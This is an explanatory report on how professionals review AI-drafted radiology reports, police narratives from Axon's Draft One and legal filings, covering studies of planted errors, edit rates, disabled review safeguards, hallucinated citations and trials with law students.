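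### Discrepancies after sign-off

Aidoc, which makes the drafting tool First Read, published a larger comparison of finished reports in November 2026. Specialist radiologists reviewed more than 20,000 cases without knowing which reports had started from a First Read draft (Imaging Technology News, *New Study Examines Radiologist Interpretation Quality With First Read AI*, 2026). First Read is still investigational, though the US Food and Drug Administration has given it a "breakthrough" designation for chest X-rays (Imaging Technology News, *FDA Grants Breakthrough Device Designation for AI That Drafts Radiology Reports*, 2026).

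| | Without First Read | With First Read |
|---|---|---|
| CT: reviewer agreed with the report | 94.5% | 97.0% |
| CT: clinically significant discrepancy | 4.4% | 2.4% |
| Chest X-ray: reviewer agreed with the report | 93.9% | 96.2% |
| Chest X-ray: clinically significant discrepancy | 4.8% | 3.3% |

If these preliminary figures are accurate, radiologists using First Read produced better reports than those working without it. But the figures come from the vendor, which gave no edit rates and didn't separate retained errors from introduced ones.

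Having two people report on every image can make the comparison fairer. In *A DeepSeek-powered AI system for automated chest radiograph interpretation in clinical practice*, one junior radiologist edited an AI draft while another wrote a report on the same X-ray without AI. The edited drafts scored higher for quality (4.36 versus 4.12) and agreement (4.30 versus 4.14). A senior radiologist then revised the reports before the hospital issued them. Researchers could use those revisions to count the draft errors that the junior radiologists missed.

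### Planted errors in report text

Radiologists can spot some errors without the scan, such as when a report describes a fracture in the left hand but gives the diagnosis for the right. Researchers measure how well radiologists catch these errors by planting them in finished reports and asking radiologists to proofread the reports.

In a 2024 study, Roman Gertz and colleagues planted 150 errors in 100 radiology reports and mixed these with 100 reports that had no planted errors. Senior radiologists found 89.3% of the planted errors on average, and less experienced radiologists found 80.0%, according to RSNA's *GPT-4 Matches Radiologists in Detecting Errors in Radiology Reports*. The best of the six radiologists found 94.7%.

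In *Error Detection in Emergency Radiology Reports Using a Large Language Model*, Shen, Wu and colleagues (2026) found a much wider gap. They gave 12 radiologists 100 Chinese emergency reports with 64 planted errors. The table pools their counts for the four radiologists at each level. In this study, attendings rank between residents and senior radiologists.

| Planted error | Seniors found | Attendings found | Residents found |
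|---|---|---|---|
| Omission, such as "fracture" for "no fracture" | 75% | 67% | 44% |
| Wrong word inserted | 88% | 59% | 41% |
| Spelling | 77% | 64% | 54% |
| Wrong side | 88% | 75% | 57% |
| Other, such as a wrong unit or date | 77% | 65% | 23% |
| All errors | 81% | 68% | 45% |

(One attending's counts by type add up to three fewer than that person's total, so a figure in the middle column may be slightly low.)

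The residents differed widely in how often they noticed a wrong side, which their average doesn't show. Two residents found 12 of 36 such errors between them, while the other two found 29 of 36. The second pair took part in a version of the test in which the language model first received six example reports, including one with a wrong side. If these residents also saw the examples, knowing what to look for may have helped them.

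These tests probably overstate how well radiologists proofread in daily work. The participants knew they were looking for errors, and half of the reports had one. The mix of errors was also unusual. Left-right mix-ups made up 28% of the planted errors in Shen's test, but 5% of the errors that a language model correctly found in 800 real reports. Omissions, which radiologists caught less often, made up 19% of the planted errors and 48% of those found in the real reports.

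Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Model–Assisted Radiology Report Quality Assurance*, tested radiologists on 335 real errors instead. Radiologists with ten, six and three years of experience found and correctly classified 67%, 53% and 45% of them, respectively. The scoring was stricter than in the other tests, because finding an error but misclassifying it counted as a miss.

The same study found that 4.6% of 95,582 reports from one hospital contained an error that a reader could identify from the text alone. Junior radiologists, not machines, had drafted all of the reports, and senior radiologists had reviewed them as part of the normal workflow.

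### Language models as proofreaders

Language models can now find at least as many of these errors as most radiologists, and much faster. GPT-4 found 82.7% of Gertz's planted errors and took 3.5 seconds per report, compared with 25.1 seconds for the fastest radiologist, according to *Agentic artificial intelligence in radiology workflow*. In Shen's test, DeepSeek-R1 found 60.9% of the errors without example reports and 84.4% with them. Qwen3, the best of five models that Wang and colleagues compared, found and correctly classified 96% of the real errors.

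*GPT-4.1 and Llama 3.3 70 fail to detect clinically relevant errors* (Akinci D'Antonoli, Adams and colleagues, 2026) reports worse results. GPT-4.1 detected 66.5% of the planted errors and Llama 3.3 detected 54.0%. Both did worst on physically impossible statements, such as "metal calcifications" in the brain, which a radiologist should recognise immediately. The test used older models and simple prompts, so the results don't show what the best current systems can do. Every report in the test contained an error, so a model that flagged everything would have scored 100%.

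False alarms matter because a radiologist has to look at each one. When DeepSeek-R1 checked the 800 real reports, it flagged 207, of which only 117 (56.5%) contained true errors. For Qwen3, 90% of flags were correct. Radiologists also sometimes disagree about whether a report contains an error. RSNA's *Generative LLMs as Automatic Proofreaders of Radiology Reports* describes a review in which Yifan Peng and colleagues gave two radiologists 200 chest X-ray reports that two models had both flagged. Both radiologists confirmed an error in 99 reports, and only one did in another 64.

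Proofreaders, whether human or machine, can miss serious errors about the scan if they check only the report's text. Wang and colleagues excluded findings that are visible only in the image. If an image model misses a lung nodule, its draft may say that the lungs are clear in both the findings and the conclusion, leaving no contradiction for a proofreader to catch. The high detection rates for planted text errors are therefore weak evidence of how often radiologists would correct a draft that misreads the image. Testing that requires giving radiologists the scan along with a flawed draft, as *The Impact of AI Assistance on Radiology Reporting* (2024) did on a small scale with simulated drafts.

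Software can also compare a report with the scan. The same review of agentic AI describes a study by Kathait and colleagues in which a prototype called ATARI looked for left-right errors in 898 reports that a commercial tool had flagged, mostly wrongly. It was 97.4% accurate using the text alone and 98.3% accurate when it could also use the images. The gain is small, but the text is usually enough to find left-right errors because they often contradict something else in the report. Images should help more with missed findings, although a model that checked its own drafts would probably miss many of the findings it had left out when writing them.

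## Police reports drafted from body-camera audio

There is hardly any data on how much police officers change AI-drafted reports, because the best-known software didn't keep its drafts during its first year and a half. Officers seem well placed to check the drafts, since they were at the scene and usually have body-camera footage for comparison.

Axon, the largest supplier of body cameras to US police, announced Draft One in spring 2024. The software drafts the narrative, the part of a police report that describes what happened, from the camera's audio alone. If the video shows something that nobody mentions, the officer has to add it.

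### From recording to report

Axon's *Draft One User Guide* (2026) describes how officers produce a draft report. When an officer stops recording, the audio uploads automatically and speech recognition software transcribes it. Five minutes later, the officer can request a draft. They choose which recordings to use and enter the type of incident, the severity of any charge and whether they made an arrest. They also pick a length between about 200 and 800 words. The software suggests details missing from the transcript, which the officer can add by typing or speaking. A language model then writes the narrative, normally in the first person.

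Where the audio lacks something a report should contain, the draft has a prompt in square brackets that starts with "INSERT". A sample draft about a speeding stop, on the cover of Axon's *Study Overview*, has seven of these prompts, including one for how the officer measured the car's speed and another for why the driver got a warning instead of a ticket. The officer must remove every prompt before submitting the report, but can delete a prompt without filling in the information. The software also adds prompts only for gaps it detects. If a suspect silently reached for a pocket, nothing in the transcript would indicate the omission.

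Officers can review the draft alongside the recording and transcript. By default, however, officers in a newly created user role can read transcripts and generate drafts but can't watch the footage until an administrator allows it.

Finally, the officer types their name under a statement that they have reviewed the report in detail, made any necessary edits and believe it matches their recollection. If the department uses Axon's records system, the officer then submits the report to a supervisor. Otherwise, they paste the text into the department's own system, and can copy up to half the draft, 250 characters at a time, before they have to sign.

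### What the safeguards can force an officer to check

Departments can switch several of these safeguards on or off.

| Safeguard | What the officer has to do | What can still go unchecked |
|---|---|---|
| INSERT prompts (always on) | Answer or delete each one | Everything the draft does state |
| Planted absurd sentences | Find and delete them | Errors that sound believable |
| Minimum change of 10%, 20%, 30% or 40% of words | Change enough text | Whether the changes correct anything |
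| Blocked incident types | Write those reports unaided | Drafts about all other incidents |
| Signed acknowledgement | Type their name | Whether they compared the draft with the recording |

In one of Axon's examples of a planted sentence, an international spy network turns out to be a group of highly trained squirrels. An officer who skims the draft will notice that but may still miss a wrong street number. Plausible errors would test review better but would also be riskier, since the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, reports that a bug let officers bypass the safeguards at least three times.

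The minimum-change setting requires a certain edit rate. Axon counts moved words, deleted words and answers to INSERT prompts as changes. The sample draft about the speeding stop has about 250 words and seven prompts, so an officer could pass a 10% threshold by answering each prompt in four words, without rereading any sentence the software wrote. Checking everything against the footage and correcting the one wrong word would not be enough to pass. Departments can choose to warn officers who fall short instead of blocking them, but careful reviewers would still get a warning to edit more.

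Many departments seem not to use the optional safeguards. *Police Departments Shouldn't Allow Officers to Use AI to Draft Police Reports* (Stanley, 2024), a white paper for the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), quotes Axon's chief executive as saying that most agencies wouldn't use the planted errors. Draft One blocks drafts about felonies and arrests by default, but Axon executives said that most agencies then using it had extended it to all incidents. A Mother Jones investigation, covered in Marketplace's *Police depts. are quietly disabling AI report safeguards* (2025), found that many departments trying the tool didn't disclose their use of AI.

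### Why edit rates were mostly unknowable

An EFF investigation published in July 2025, based on public records from police agencies, found that Draft One saved neither the draft nor any later edited version. The draft was gone once an officer had copied the text and closed the window. The audit logs recorded that an officer had requested a draft and signed the acknowledgement, but not what the officer had changed.

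These logs would have allowed a rough use rate, by dividing signatures by requests, though an officer might request several drafts for one report. Even finding the reports was difficult. The police in Lafayette, Indiana, told EFF that they couldn't list the ones that began in Draft One. The Palm Beach County Sheriff's Office in Florida, which puts a disclosure at the bottom of each, found more than 3,000 from about four months with a keyword search. (Axon's 2026 manual describes a report that covers every user's activity.)

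Axon deleted the drafts on purpose. An Axon product manager said in a roundtable that the company didn't want to "create more disclosure headaches" for police and prosecutors, who may have to hand evidence to the defence. Another Axon employee argued that nobody expects an officer with a word processor to save every version. EFF replied that a Draft One report, unlike a word-processed report, combines text from Axon's software and the officer. EFF's argument is stronger, because the draft is the only direct evidence of what the software contributed.

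Axon could still study the edits. Its *FAQ* (2025) explains that for agencies in its data-sharing programme, a language model compares drafts with submitted reports and summarises the differences. Axon expects the additions to include physical evidence, witness and suspect statements, and charges and court dates, but the FAQ gives no figures. Axon's *Detailed Description of Use Case* sets out a plan to learn each agency's preferred style from its edits, keeping only rules that appear in more than 60% of that agency's pairs of drafts and reports. Matching style should lower the edit rate without making the drafts more accurate.

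The closest figure to a published edit rate comes from Oklahoma City. Before the police there introduced Draft One, officers compared its drafts with reports they had written themselves. A detective told the US Justice Department's COPS Office (2025) that "about half the time, no changes had to be made", and that otherwise officers filled in missing information. This estimate is one person's recollection of a training exercise and is not based on a count.

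Axon scheduled a new setting for December 2025 that would let US agencies keep the original draft. The setting is off by default and saves only the unedited text, but that text and the filed report are enough to calculate an edit rate. Tracing errors is harder, because Draft One doesn't store the details the officer typed or spoke before the software wrote the draft. If the footage doesn't support a statement in the draft, the software may have invented it or the officer may have supplied it.

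### Writing time

Axon's marketing quoted an officer whose department had cut report-writing time by 82%. According to Proof News' *Can AI Replace Cops' Work?*, the figure came from officers' own estimates. In *No Man's Hand*, Adams, Barter and colleagues (2024) tested the claim with the police in Manchester, New Hampshire. They randomly assigned 85 patrol officers to use Axon's Draft One or to write as usual, and timed 755 reports from opening to submission.

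The difference in time wasn't significant. In an analysis that limits the influence of very long reports, officers with Draft One took about 2% less time, with a plausible range from 20% less to 20% more. That range rules out a saving anywhere near 82%, but not a modest one. The timing covers the whole report, including separate entries for each person and piece of property, so it can't show whether officers who typed less spent longer checking.

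About half of the officers who used Draft One nevertheless said it had saved them time, as Adams recounts in RTI International's *Just Letting AI Write Your Reports* (2026). This is a reason to discount other self-reported savings, such as the 22 minutes per report that officers estimated for a different system in *Auto-Drafting Police Reports from Noisy ASR Outputs* (2025). Techdirt's *Anchorage Police Department* (2025) reports that police in Anchorage, Alaska, dropped Draft One after a three-month trial, and its headline says the tool doesn't save time.

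### Two blind comparisons of quality

For its *Study Overview*, Axon compared 59 narratives that officers wrote alone with 59 that officers drafted with Draft One, edited and submitted. Twenty-four outside experts in policing, criminal law and equity rated the narratives from 1 to 5 without knowing how each had been written.

| Average score | Officer only | Draft One |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 3.73 | 3.83 |
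| Neutrality | 4.12 | 4.13 |
| Objectivity | 4.11 | 4.12 |
| Terminology | 3.97 | 4.20 |
| Coherence | 3.75 | 4.05 |

Axon reports only the last two differences as statistically significant, and neither would remain significant after a strict correction for testing five dimensions. More importantly, the five dimensions don't include accuracy, and Axon doesn't mention giving the experts any footage, so a fluent narrative that put the knife in the wrong person's hand could have received full marks. Draft One narratives also used fewer "very active" words, such as "run", about suspects. Axon suggests that this better supports the presumption of innocence, but if the suspect did run, the calmer wording is less accurate.

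The Boulder Police Department in Colorado describes this study on its website as a randomised controlled trial. Axon randomised which experts read which narratives, but it didn't randomly assign officers to use the software, so the officers or incidents behind the Draft One narratives may have differed from those behind the other narratives.

In a later study, Adams and colleagues gave 80 reports from the randomised trial in Manchester to 92 supervisors from around the country, who averaged almost 22 years of experience in approving reports. According to the ACLU, 20 of the reports had begun as Draft One drafts. The supervisors did no better than chance at guessing which ones. They saw no overall difference in quality, but they rated the AI-assisted reports lower for accuracy, by enough to move a typical report from the 50th percentile to about the 36th.

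This result is only suggestive. It rests on 20 AI-assisted reports, and accuracy was one of six dimensions, so the correction that weakens Axon's findings would weaken this one too. The supervisors also judged how accurate the reports seemed and did not count errors against the footage. But they read the signed versions, and they found no sign that officers' editing had made the AI-assisted reports better than ordinary ones.

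A supervisor's approval is supposed to be a second check. In this study, supervisors approved about 22% of reports whether or not AI had helped write them, even though they rated the AI-assisted ones as less complete, as one would expect of text that began as a transcript.

### Errors caught and errors missed

Most of the errors that have become public are ones that somebody caught. In Heber City, Utah, a draft report said that an officer had turned into a frog, an error that was obvious without any safeguard. The body camera had picked up the film *The Princess and the Frog* playing in the background, according to Axios' *How AI turned a Utah police officer into a frog* (2026).

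Officers in Lafayette caught less obvious mistakes in Form One, another Axon product, which fills in names, number plates and other fields. Techdirt's *Axon Insists Its AI Makes Police Reports Easier* (2026) quotes emailed complaints that it got names and plates wrong even when someone had stated them clearly on camera. One officer wrote that a form that used to take 30 seconds now took three minutes. Axon replied that Lafayette had early access to the product. In Oklahoma City, a draft included what an English-speaking victim said but nothing from the other person, who spoke no English. A police captain noticed the omission, but an officer who couldn't understand the other person would have struggled to fill it in.

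There seems to be no published count of errors that survived into filed reports, and because the drafts were deleted, nobody outside Axon could have traced such an error to the software. The prosecutor's office in King County, which includes Seattle, announced in September 2024 that it wouldn't accept AI-assisted narratives. According to a memo quoted by EFF (2024), its chief deputy expected some errors to be "so small that they will be missed in review". In EFF's plausible example, a person who says "yeah" to show they are listening could appear in the report as agreeing to something, or even confessing. The officer would remember hearing the word and find it in the transcript, so they could miss the error.

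### The officer's recollection as evidence

A police report is often the only official record of an incident (Ferguson 2025, *Generative Suspicion and the Risks of AI-Assisted Police Reports*). It influences decisions about charges, detention and plea bargains. Officers typically rely on it for details when they testify months or years later, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *How to Safely Bring AI into Law Enforcement*.

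Stanley mainly argues that the report and the footage are useful because they are separate evidence. The camera records what was audible and in view, and the officer remembers other things, such as whether someone seemed frightened or hostile. But information that a person encounters after an event can easily change what they remember of it. If an officer reads a draft based on the recording before writing anything down, the court may get the recording and a summary of it instead of two independent accounts. Stanley also worries that background audio the officer never heard could supply an after-the-fact justification for an unlawful search.

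A second concern is that reviewing a text leaves a weaker memory than writing one. Adams, a former police officer, told RTI International that a sergeant would remember a report they wrote much better than one they had only read. Adams suggests officers start with their own notes or outline, let the software turn these into prose, and then work through every sentence. Christian Quinn, a former deputy police chief, fears that an officer under cross-examination will say the AI wrote the report and they only signed it. Axon's chief executive told Fortune (2024) that prosecutors never want to hear an officer say this.

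A Boulder spokesperson told Westword that every report is entirely the responsibility of the officer who writes it. In Aurora, Colorado, officers typically paste the draft into a Word document and revise it before transferring it to the records system. Boulder's police chief says anyone can check a report against the video, and told the COPS Office that supervisors would do so in monthly audits. Those audits could find errors in signed reports.

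None of this evidence rebuts the argument about memory, and some of it supports Stanley. Boulder's website lists as a benefit that drafts can provide details officers "may have forgotten", and Fortune describes an Oklahoma City draft that included a car's colour, which the officer didn't remember hearing. Such a detail may well be correct, but once the officer signs the report as their own recollection, a jury can't tell that the detail came from the recording. Experiments would be needed to show how often such details change what officers believe they saw, and Stanley cites none with AI drafts.

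Stanley proposes that officers dictate their own account and that software transcribe and tidy it, with the audio kept as evidence. Draft One now comes close to this by letting officers narrate an incident without selecting any footage, but it doesn't keep the narration.

### Laws on disclosure and drafts

Two states passed laws on AI-written police reports in 2025, and EFF expected many more to follow in 2026. Utah's SB 180 requires a disclaimer on any report that AI wrote in whole or in part, and the officer must certify that they checked it for accuracy. California's SB 524, now Penal Code section 13663, took effect on 1 January 2026. In addition to the signature, first draft and audit trail, it requires every page to disclose the use of AI, according to Police1. The California State Assembly's analysis of the bill also treats software that turns an officer's dictation into a narrative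 as covered, so Stanley's alternative would probably fall under the same rules.

What an outsider could measure depends on which texts survive.

| Available texts | What someone with access could measure |
|---|---|
| Filed report with a disclosure (Utah) | How many reports began with AI |
| Filed report with a disclosure, plus footage | Errors in those reports, but not whether the software or the officer made them |
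| First draft and filed report (California) | Edit rate, retention rate and unedited share |
| First draft, filed report and footage | Correction rate, retained errors and introduced errors |

The main obstacle to measuring edit rates is access to the reports. EFF notes that California exempts police reports from public records requests, so a researcher would probably need a department's cooperation. A defence lawyer who obtained the AI draft could compare it with the final report in one client's case, but couldn't calculate an edit rate for the whole department.

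California departments also have to change Draft One's default setting, which doesn't keep the first drafts that the state requires them to retain. Another setting deletes drafts along with the footage they came from, and Axon warns in its manual against using it if departments must keep reports longer than footage.

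## Court filings, legal memos and judicial opinions

Errors in signed court filings are much more public than errors in police reports, because the opposing lawyers and the judge can look up every case a filing cites. The lawyer who signs the filing can look up the cases first, though the most complete databases charge for access. Nobody outside a law firm checks a memo that stays inside it, so most of the evidence about retained errors in legal work comes from court filings.

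AI legal drafts often contain errors that lawyers need to catch. In *Who Checks the Citations?*, Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026) gave 92 legal drafting prompts to eight versions of ChatGPT and checked more than 8,000 citations. They counted a citation as hallucinated if the case didn't exist or its name didn't match the reference. The rate fell from about 25% with early models to 1.2% with a mid-2024 version of GPT-4o, then rose to 6.6% with GPT-5.1 in late 2025. At that rate, a brief with 20 citations would contain an average of 1.3 hallucinated ones. The newer models also cited more cases per document, and the cases were more obscure, which makes them harder to check.

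UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) reports that legal research tools hallucinated on 17% to 33% of queries in a study by Magesh and colleagues, even though these tools retrieve real legal sources before answering. That rate is per answer, so it isn't comparable with the rates per citation.

### The signer's duty to check

Rule 11 requires a "reasonable" inquiry but does not specify how much a lawyer should check, and neither does the American Bar Association's 2024 guidance on generative AI, Formal Opinion 512. The amount "will necessarily depend on the GAI tool and the specific task", according to a passage of the opinion quoted by Vaquill AI (2026), a legal data company.

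Some newer rules are more specific. According to UNC Law Library, Florida's Supreme Court amended its rules in May 2026 to require verification in filings that the cited authorities exist and are cited accurately. *Commit or Abstain?* (2026) describes a Texas proposal under which signers would confirm that their citations, quotations and holdings (what a court decided on a point of law) aren't fabricated. The federal appeals court for the Fifth Circuit considered a certification rule for AI but decided against it.

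Lawyers are also responsible for text that someone else drafted. In a Delaware case, a local lawyer said the brief had arrived at the last minute but took responsibility for its fabricated citations. The judge found that all three lawyers had broken professional conduct rules but imposed $3,000 sanctions only on the other two, according to Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared*.

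### Charlotin's database

*AI Hallucination Cases*, by the researcher Damien Charlotin, lists court decisions from around the world that found or implied that someone had relied on hallucinated material. It also includes some decisions in which AI use was alleged but not confirmed. The list had 2,184 cases on 10 October 2026, up from 1,455 in mid-May. Vaquill AI broke down the US entries by who had used the material.

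| Who relied on the material | US entries | Share |
|---|---|---|
| People representing themselves | 885 | 59% |
| Lawyers | 587 | 39% |
| Others, such as experts and judges | About 20 | 1% |
| Total | 1,492 | |

The US entries involving lawyers rose from 14 in 2024 to 207 in 2025 and 361 in 2026 up to October. Only 116 of the 587 entries record a professional sanction, because the database also includes warnings and other outcomes.

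Lawyers make up a smaller share of the cases in *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker*, a list compiled by the barrister Matthew Lee (2026). Of its 100 entries, 64 involve people representing themselves, 18 involve lawyers, and the rest are mixed or unclear. The list includes suspected and disputed cases.

Charlotin also classifies errors by type, such as fabricated cases, false quotations and misrepresented cases, but totals for each type are harder to find. A summary on the website Note, which may draw on other data, reports that more than half of the errors in US incidents were nonexistent cases, citations or other authorities, and that over 80% were in citations of case law rather than statutes or regulations.

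### What the count leaves out

The number of cases can't be turned into an error rate because nobody knows how many filings lawyers have drafted with AI. The rise since 2024 could reflect more use of AI, less careful checking, or more judges and opponents looking for fake citations. The database also includes an error only if someone catches it and a court writes about it. If an opponent points out a fake case and the lawyer quietly corrects it, there may be no decision to list.

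Even the counts of published decisions differ. According to UNC Law Library, in early June 2026 Charlotin's database had 1,058 US cases, while the research service Lexis had put warnings on 889 decisions and its competitor Westlaw on 797.

Without a count of all AI-assisted filings, it is also hard to tell which lawyers are careless. In *Who's Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court?*, Pfefferkorn examined 114 US cases involving lawyers and found that 90% of the firms were solo practices or had no more than 25 lawyers. Small firms may check less, perhaps because they have fewer staff and cheaper research subscriptions. But they may also file more AI-assisted documents, or face opponents more likely to report a mistake.

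Subtler errors are probably underrepresented. A search of a legal database can expose an invented case, but a reviewer has to read a real case to find out that it doesn't support the argument. In *How Can AI Augment Access to Justice?* (2025), a public defender described asking a legal research tool whether Missouri recognises temporary insanity as a defence. The tool might give a reasonable-sounding answer and cite a real case that doesn't support it.

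Liu and colleagues tested whether software could find such errors by planting them in excerpts from appeal briefs filed between 2012 and 2021. GPT-5, with access to searchable legal databases, found 95% of the altered quotations, 83% of the misstated holdings and 53% of the wrong page references. In an earlier version of the results, in Princeton CITP's *Can AI reduce burdens on courts by automatically verifying citations?*, it found every nonexistent case. GPT-5's overall scores imply that about six in ten of its warnings were false alarms, so a lawyer would still have a lot to check by hand. GPT-5 is no longer a leading model, and current ones may do better.

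The software also found more than ten citation mistakes that the briefs' human authors had made and missed. Lawyers were leaving citation errors in filings before they had AI drafts, and a count of AI cases doesn't include a baseline rate for such errors.

A reviewer who checks every citation can still miss an invented fact. In Bloomberg Law's *AI Slop Filings Show Lawyers Must Do More Than Check Citations*, a lawyer describes an opponent's brief that cited real case law, but one of the declarations it referred to didn't exist. To catch that, a reviewer would have to check the brief against the evidence in the case as well as the law.

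### Three filings with failed checks

The best-known case is *Mata v. Avianca*, a personal injury claim against an airline. The claimant's lawyers used ChatGPT to look for cases because their research subscription gave them limited access to federal decisions. They filed a brief citing at least six decisions that didn't exist. When the airline's lawyers and the court questioned the citations, the claimant's lawyers stood by them and submitted copies of the decisions that ChatGPT had also written. They had checked the draft against more ChatGPT output instead of court records. In June 2023, the judge fined the two lawyers and their firm $5,000, largely because of their conduct after the problem came to light.

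The judge attached one of the invented decisions to the ruling as an example. Westlaw and Lexis copied its full text into their databases and added links from it to other fake cases. Within a few days, both had replaced the text with an image.

Sullivan & Cromwell, a much larger firm with more than 900 lawyers, missed the same kind of error in an emergency motion it filed on 9 April 2026 in the bankruptcy of Prince Global Holdings. The motion contained fabricated citations and misquoted authorities, according to Canadian Lawyer's *Sullivan & Cromwell apologizes to US bankruptcy judge for AI‑generated errors*. The opposing firm, Boies Schiller Flexner, flagged the errors.

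In a letter to the judge on 18 April about AI errors in a court filing, Sullivan & Cromwell partner Andrew Dietderich wrote that the firm's AI policies had not been followed and that its separate citation review had missed the errors (Legal IT Insider's *Sullivan & Cromwell apologises for hallucinated material in court filing*). A reviewer who tried to open every cited case would have found at least the nonexistent ones, so the review was presumably rushed or incomplete. The firm filed a corrected motion and rechecked its other filings in the case. It found no more errors that it believed came from AI, according to Law360's *Sullivan & Cromwell Alerts SDNY To AI Errors In Ch. 15 Case* (2026).

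Vaquill AI reports that in *Couvrette v. Wisnovsky*, an Oregon case, fake cases were deleted from a filing but the statements of law they had supported were left in. The court ruled that this was not a correction and called it a coverup. An edit rate would count the deletions as changes, even though the unsupported statements remained. Penalties and fees in the case came to about $110,000, the largest amount for any US entry involving a lawyer.

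### Two judges' withdrawn rulings

In July 2025, two US federal judges withdrew rulings that contained errors after their staff used AI. Neals (2025) and Wingate (2025) explained what happened in letters to the federal courts' administrative office, following questions from Senator Chuck Grassley.

| | Judge Neals, New Jersey | Judge Wingate, Mississippi |
|---|---|---|
| Ruling | Opinion in a securities case, 30 June | Temporary restraining order, 20 July |
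| Use of AI | An intern researched the law with ChatGPT, against the judge's policy | A law clerk used Perplexity to help draft the order |
| Who raised the errors | Defence lawyers, in a letter on 22 July | The defendants, in a motion |
| New safeguards | A written AI policy and more thorough review | Review by a second clerk, with every cited case printed and attached |

According to MeriTalk, Wingate's order named people who weren't parties to the case, misquoted a statute and referred to declarations by four people who had nothing to do with the case. Comparing the order with the case file could have revealed most of these errors.

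Both judges wrote that their drafts normally go through several levels of review, including citation-checking software whose results the clerks verify, but that in each case an early draft had gone onto the public docket without this review. If so, the errors show that court staff could issue a draft as a ruling before anyone had checked it, but not how well review in chambers works. Neither judge says whether they had read the draft themselves.

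Wingate's new requirement to attach printed cases is probably a more useful safeguard than Neals's written ban on AI. The printouts give the reviewer the source record and make a nonexistent case obvious. A written ban helps only if staff follow it, and the intern had already ignored a spoken one.

### Trials with law students

Court cases show only the errors that somebody caught, but researchers running a trial can check everything participants submit. *Lawyering in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Choi, Monahan and Schwarcz, 2024) reports the first randomised trial, in which some law students had access to GPT-4. GPT-4 made them much faster but improved the quality of their work only slightly and inconsistently.

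*AI-Powered Lawyering* (Schwarcz, Manning and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger trial of newer tools, in which 127 law students completed six assignments, such as writing a persuasive letter or analysing a complaint. The students worked without AI, with OpenAI's o1-preview, or with Vincent AI, a legal research tool that retrieves sources before answering. The table combines results reported by LawNext (2025) and Law360's *Newer AI Chatbots May Improve Law Student Performance*.

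| | No AI | Vincent AI | o1-preview |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quality gain on four assignments | | 8% to 15% | 10% to 28% |
| Time saved on five assignments | | 14% to 37% | 12% to 28% |
| Fabrications in submitted work | 4 | 3 | 11 |

The higher quality scores mostly reflected clearer, better organised and more professional writing. The evidence that the tools improved accuracy was mixed, and Vincent AI reduced accuracy on one assignment. A supervisor who judged the students' work by how well it read could therefore have missed that it was no more accurate.

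If every student completed all six assignments and the three conditions were evenly split, each condition produced about 254 documents. The rate would then be one fabrication per 23 documents with o1-preview and one per 64 without AI. With so few fabrications, the difference could be due to chance. The counts come from finished work, so they include any errors the students introduced themselves.

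In April 2026, four University of Minnesota professors published a trial in which about 100 students used Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro at different stages of a project. According to Midwest Frontier AI's *Does AI Erode Legal Reasoning?*, the students first had up to 75 minutes to write a memo summarising a legal rule from five supplied sources, one group with Gemini and the other without. Everyone then answered questions about the law and wrote a second memo applying it to new facts, both without AI. Finally, they all had 20 minutes to revise the second memo with Gemini.

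Students who used AI for the first of two memos finished faster and produced work that was 50% to 70% better, according to University of Minnesota Law School's *Research Insights*. They also wrote better second memos and showed no loss of understanding. This is some evidence against the worry, raised about police reports, that people learn less from a text when AI helps write it. But the students had the sources to read and could consult their first memo while writing the second, whereas a police officer may have to recall an incident months later.

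The final revision was less successful. Weaker memos often improved, but stronger ones sometimes got worse. Inconsistent grading could explain part of this pattern, since a memo that got a lucky high mark the first time would tend to score lower the second time even if unchanged. Still, the decline is a reason not to assume that more revision improves a document, especially under a tight deadline.

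### Why law firms' drafts are hard to study

The published accounts of these trials don't include edit rates, and court databases can't provide them because they contain only the filed versions, not the AI drafts. Unlike Axon's early police drafts, law firms' AI drafts may still exist, but outsiders rarely see them. They can contain confidential information about clients, and US law generally protects documents prepared for a lawsuit from disclosure to the other side. A firm would also have little to gain from showing researchers how many errors its lawyers had missed.

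Even a firm willing to share its drafts might not have complete ones. A lawyer may ask a chatbot for one paragraph, copy half of it into a brief and rewrite the rest, leaving no single draft to compare with the filing. Courts often can't establish which tool a lawyer used, let alone what text it produced. Of the 587 US entries involving lawyers, 466 list the tool as "Implied" or "Unidentified".

Editing is more practical to measure in research trials. If researchers saved the tools' output along with the students' final work, they could calculate an edit rate and a correction rate without exposing any client's information.

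## Experiments comparing a blank page with a flawed draft

Professionals also make mistakes when they write unaided, so measuring a draft's effect on errors takes an experiment. Ideally, researchers know the correct answer to each case and the errors in each draft. The same professionals work on all the cases and are randomly assigned to write each document from scratch or edit a draft. Someone who doesn't know which documents began as AI drafts then scores the finished versions against the correct answers. Any consistent difference in errors should come from the drafts. None of the trials below clearly has all of these features.

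### What each missing feature costs

Researchers need texts written from scratch to compare with edited drafts. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Human-in-the-Loop Interactive Report Generation for Chronic Disease Adherence*, had three physicians rate 24 AI-drafted reports on a scale where 5 stood for their usual manual reports. The drafts averaged 4.86, and the paper concludes that they matched manual practice. But nobody wrote any reports by hand for the study, so the score of 5 for manual reports was assumed rather than measured.

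The reported results of a mammography experiment by Dratsch and colleagues also don't show how many mammograms the radiologists would have rated correctly without AI. According to the review *Augmentation or erosion?*, very experienced radiologists rated 82.3% of mammograms correctly when the AI's suggestion was right and 45.5% when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, the figures were 79.7% and 19.8%.

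If professionals choose whether to use AI drafts, those who use them may differ from the start from those who don't. Heilmeyer, Lyssenko and colleagues (2026), in *Implementation outcomes of AI documentation support in routine clinical practice*, let eye clinicians in Freiburg make this choice. Four months of earlier data help to show how the two groups differed, but the clinicians who chose the drafts might have changed how they work even without them.

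Having the same people write from scratch and edit drafts removes differences between individuals from the comparison. In *Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation*, six emergency physicians in Seoul wrote notes on 50 cases by hand, took an hour's break and then edited drafts for the same cases. Their median time fell from 69.5 to 32 seconds, but because they saw each case twice, some of that saving could come from already knowing the patients.

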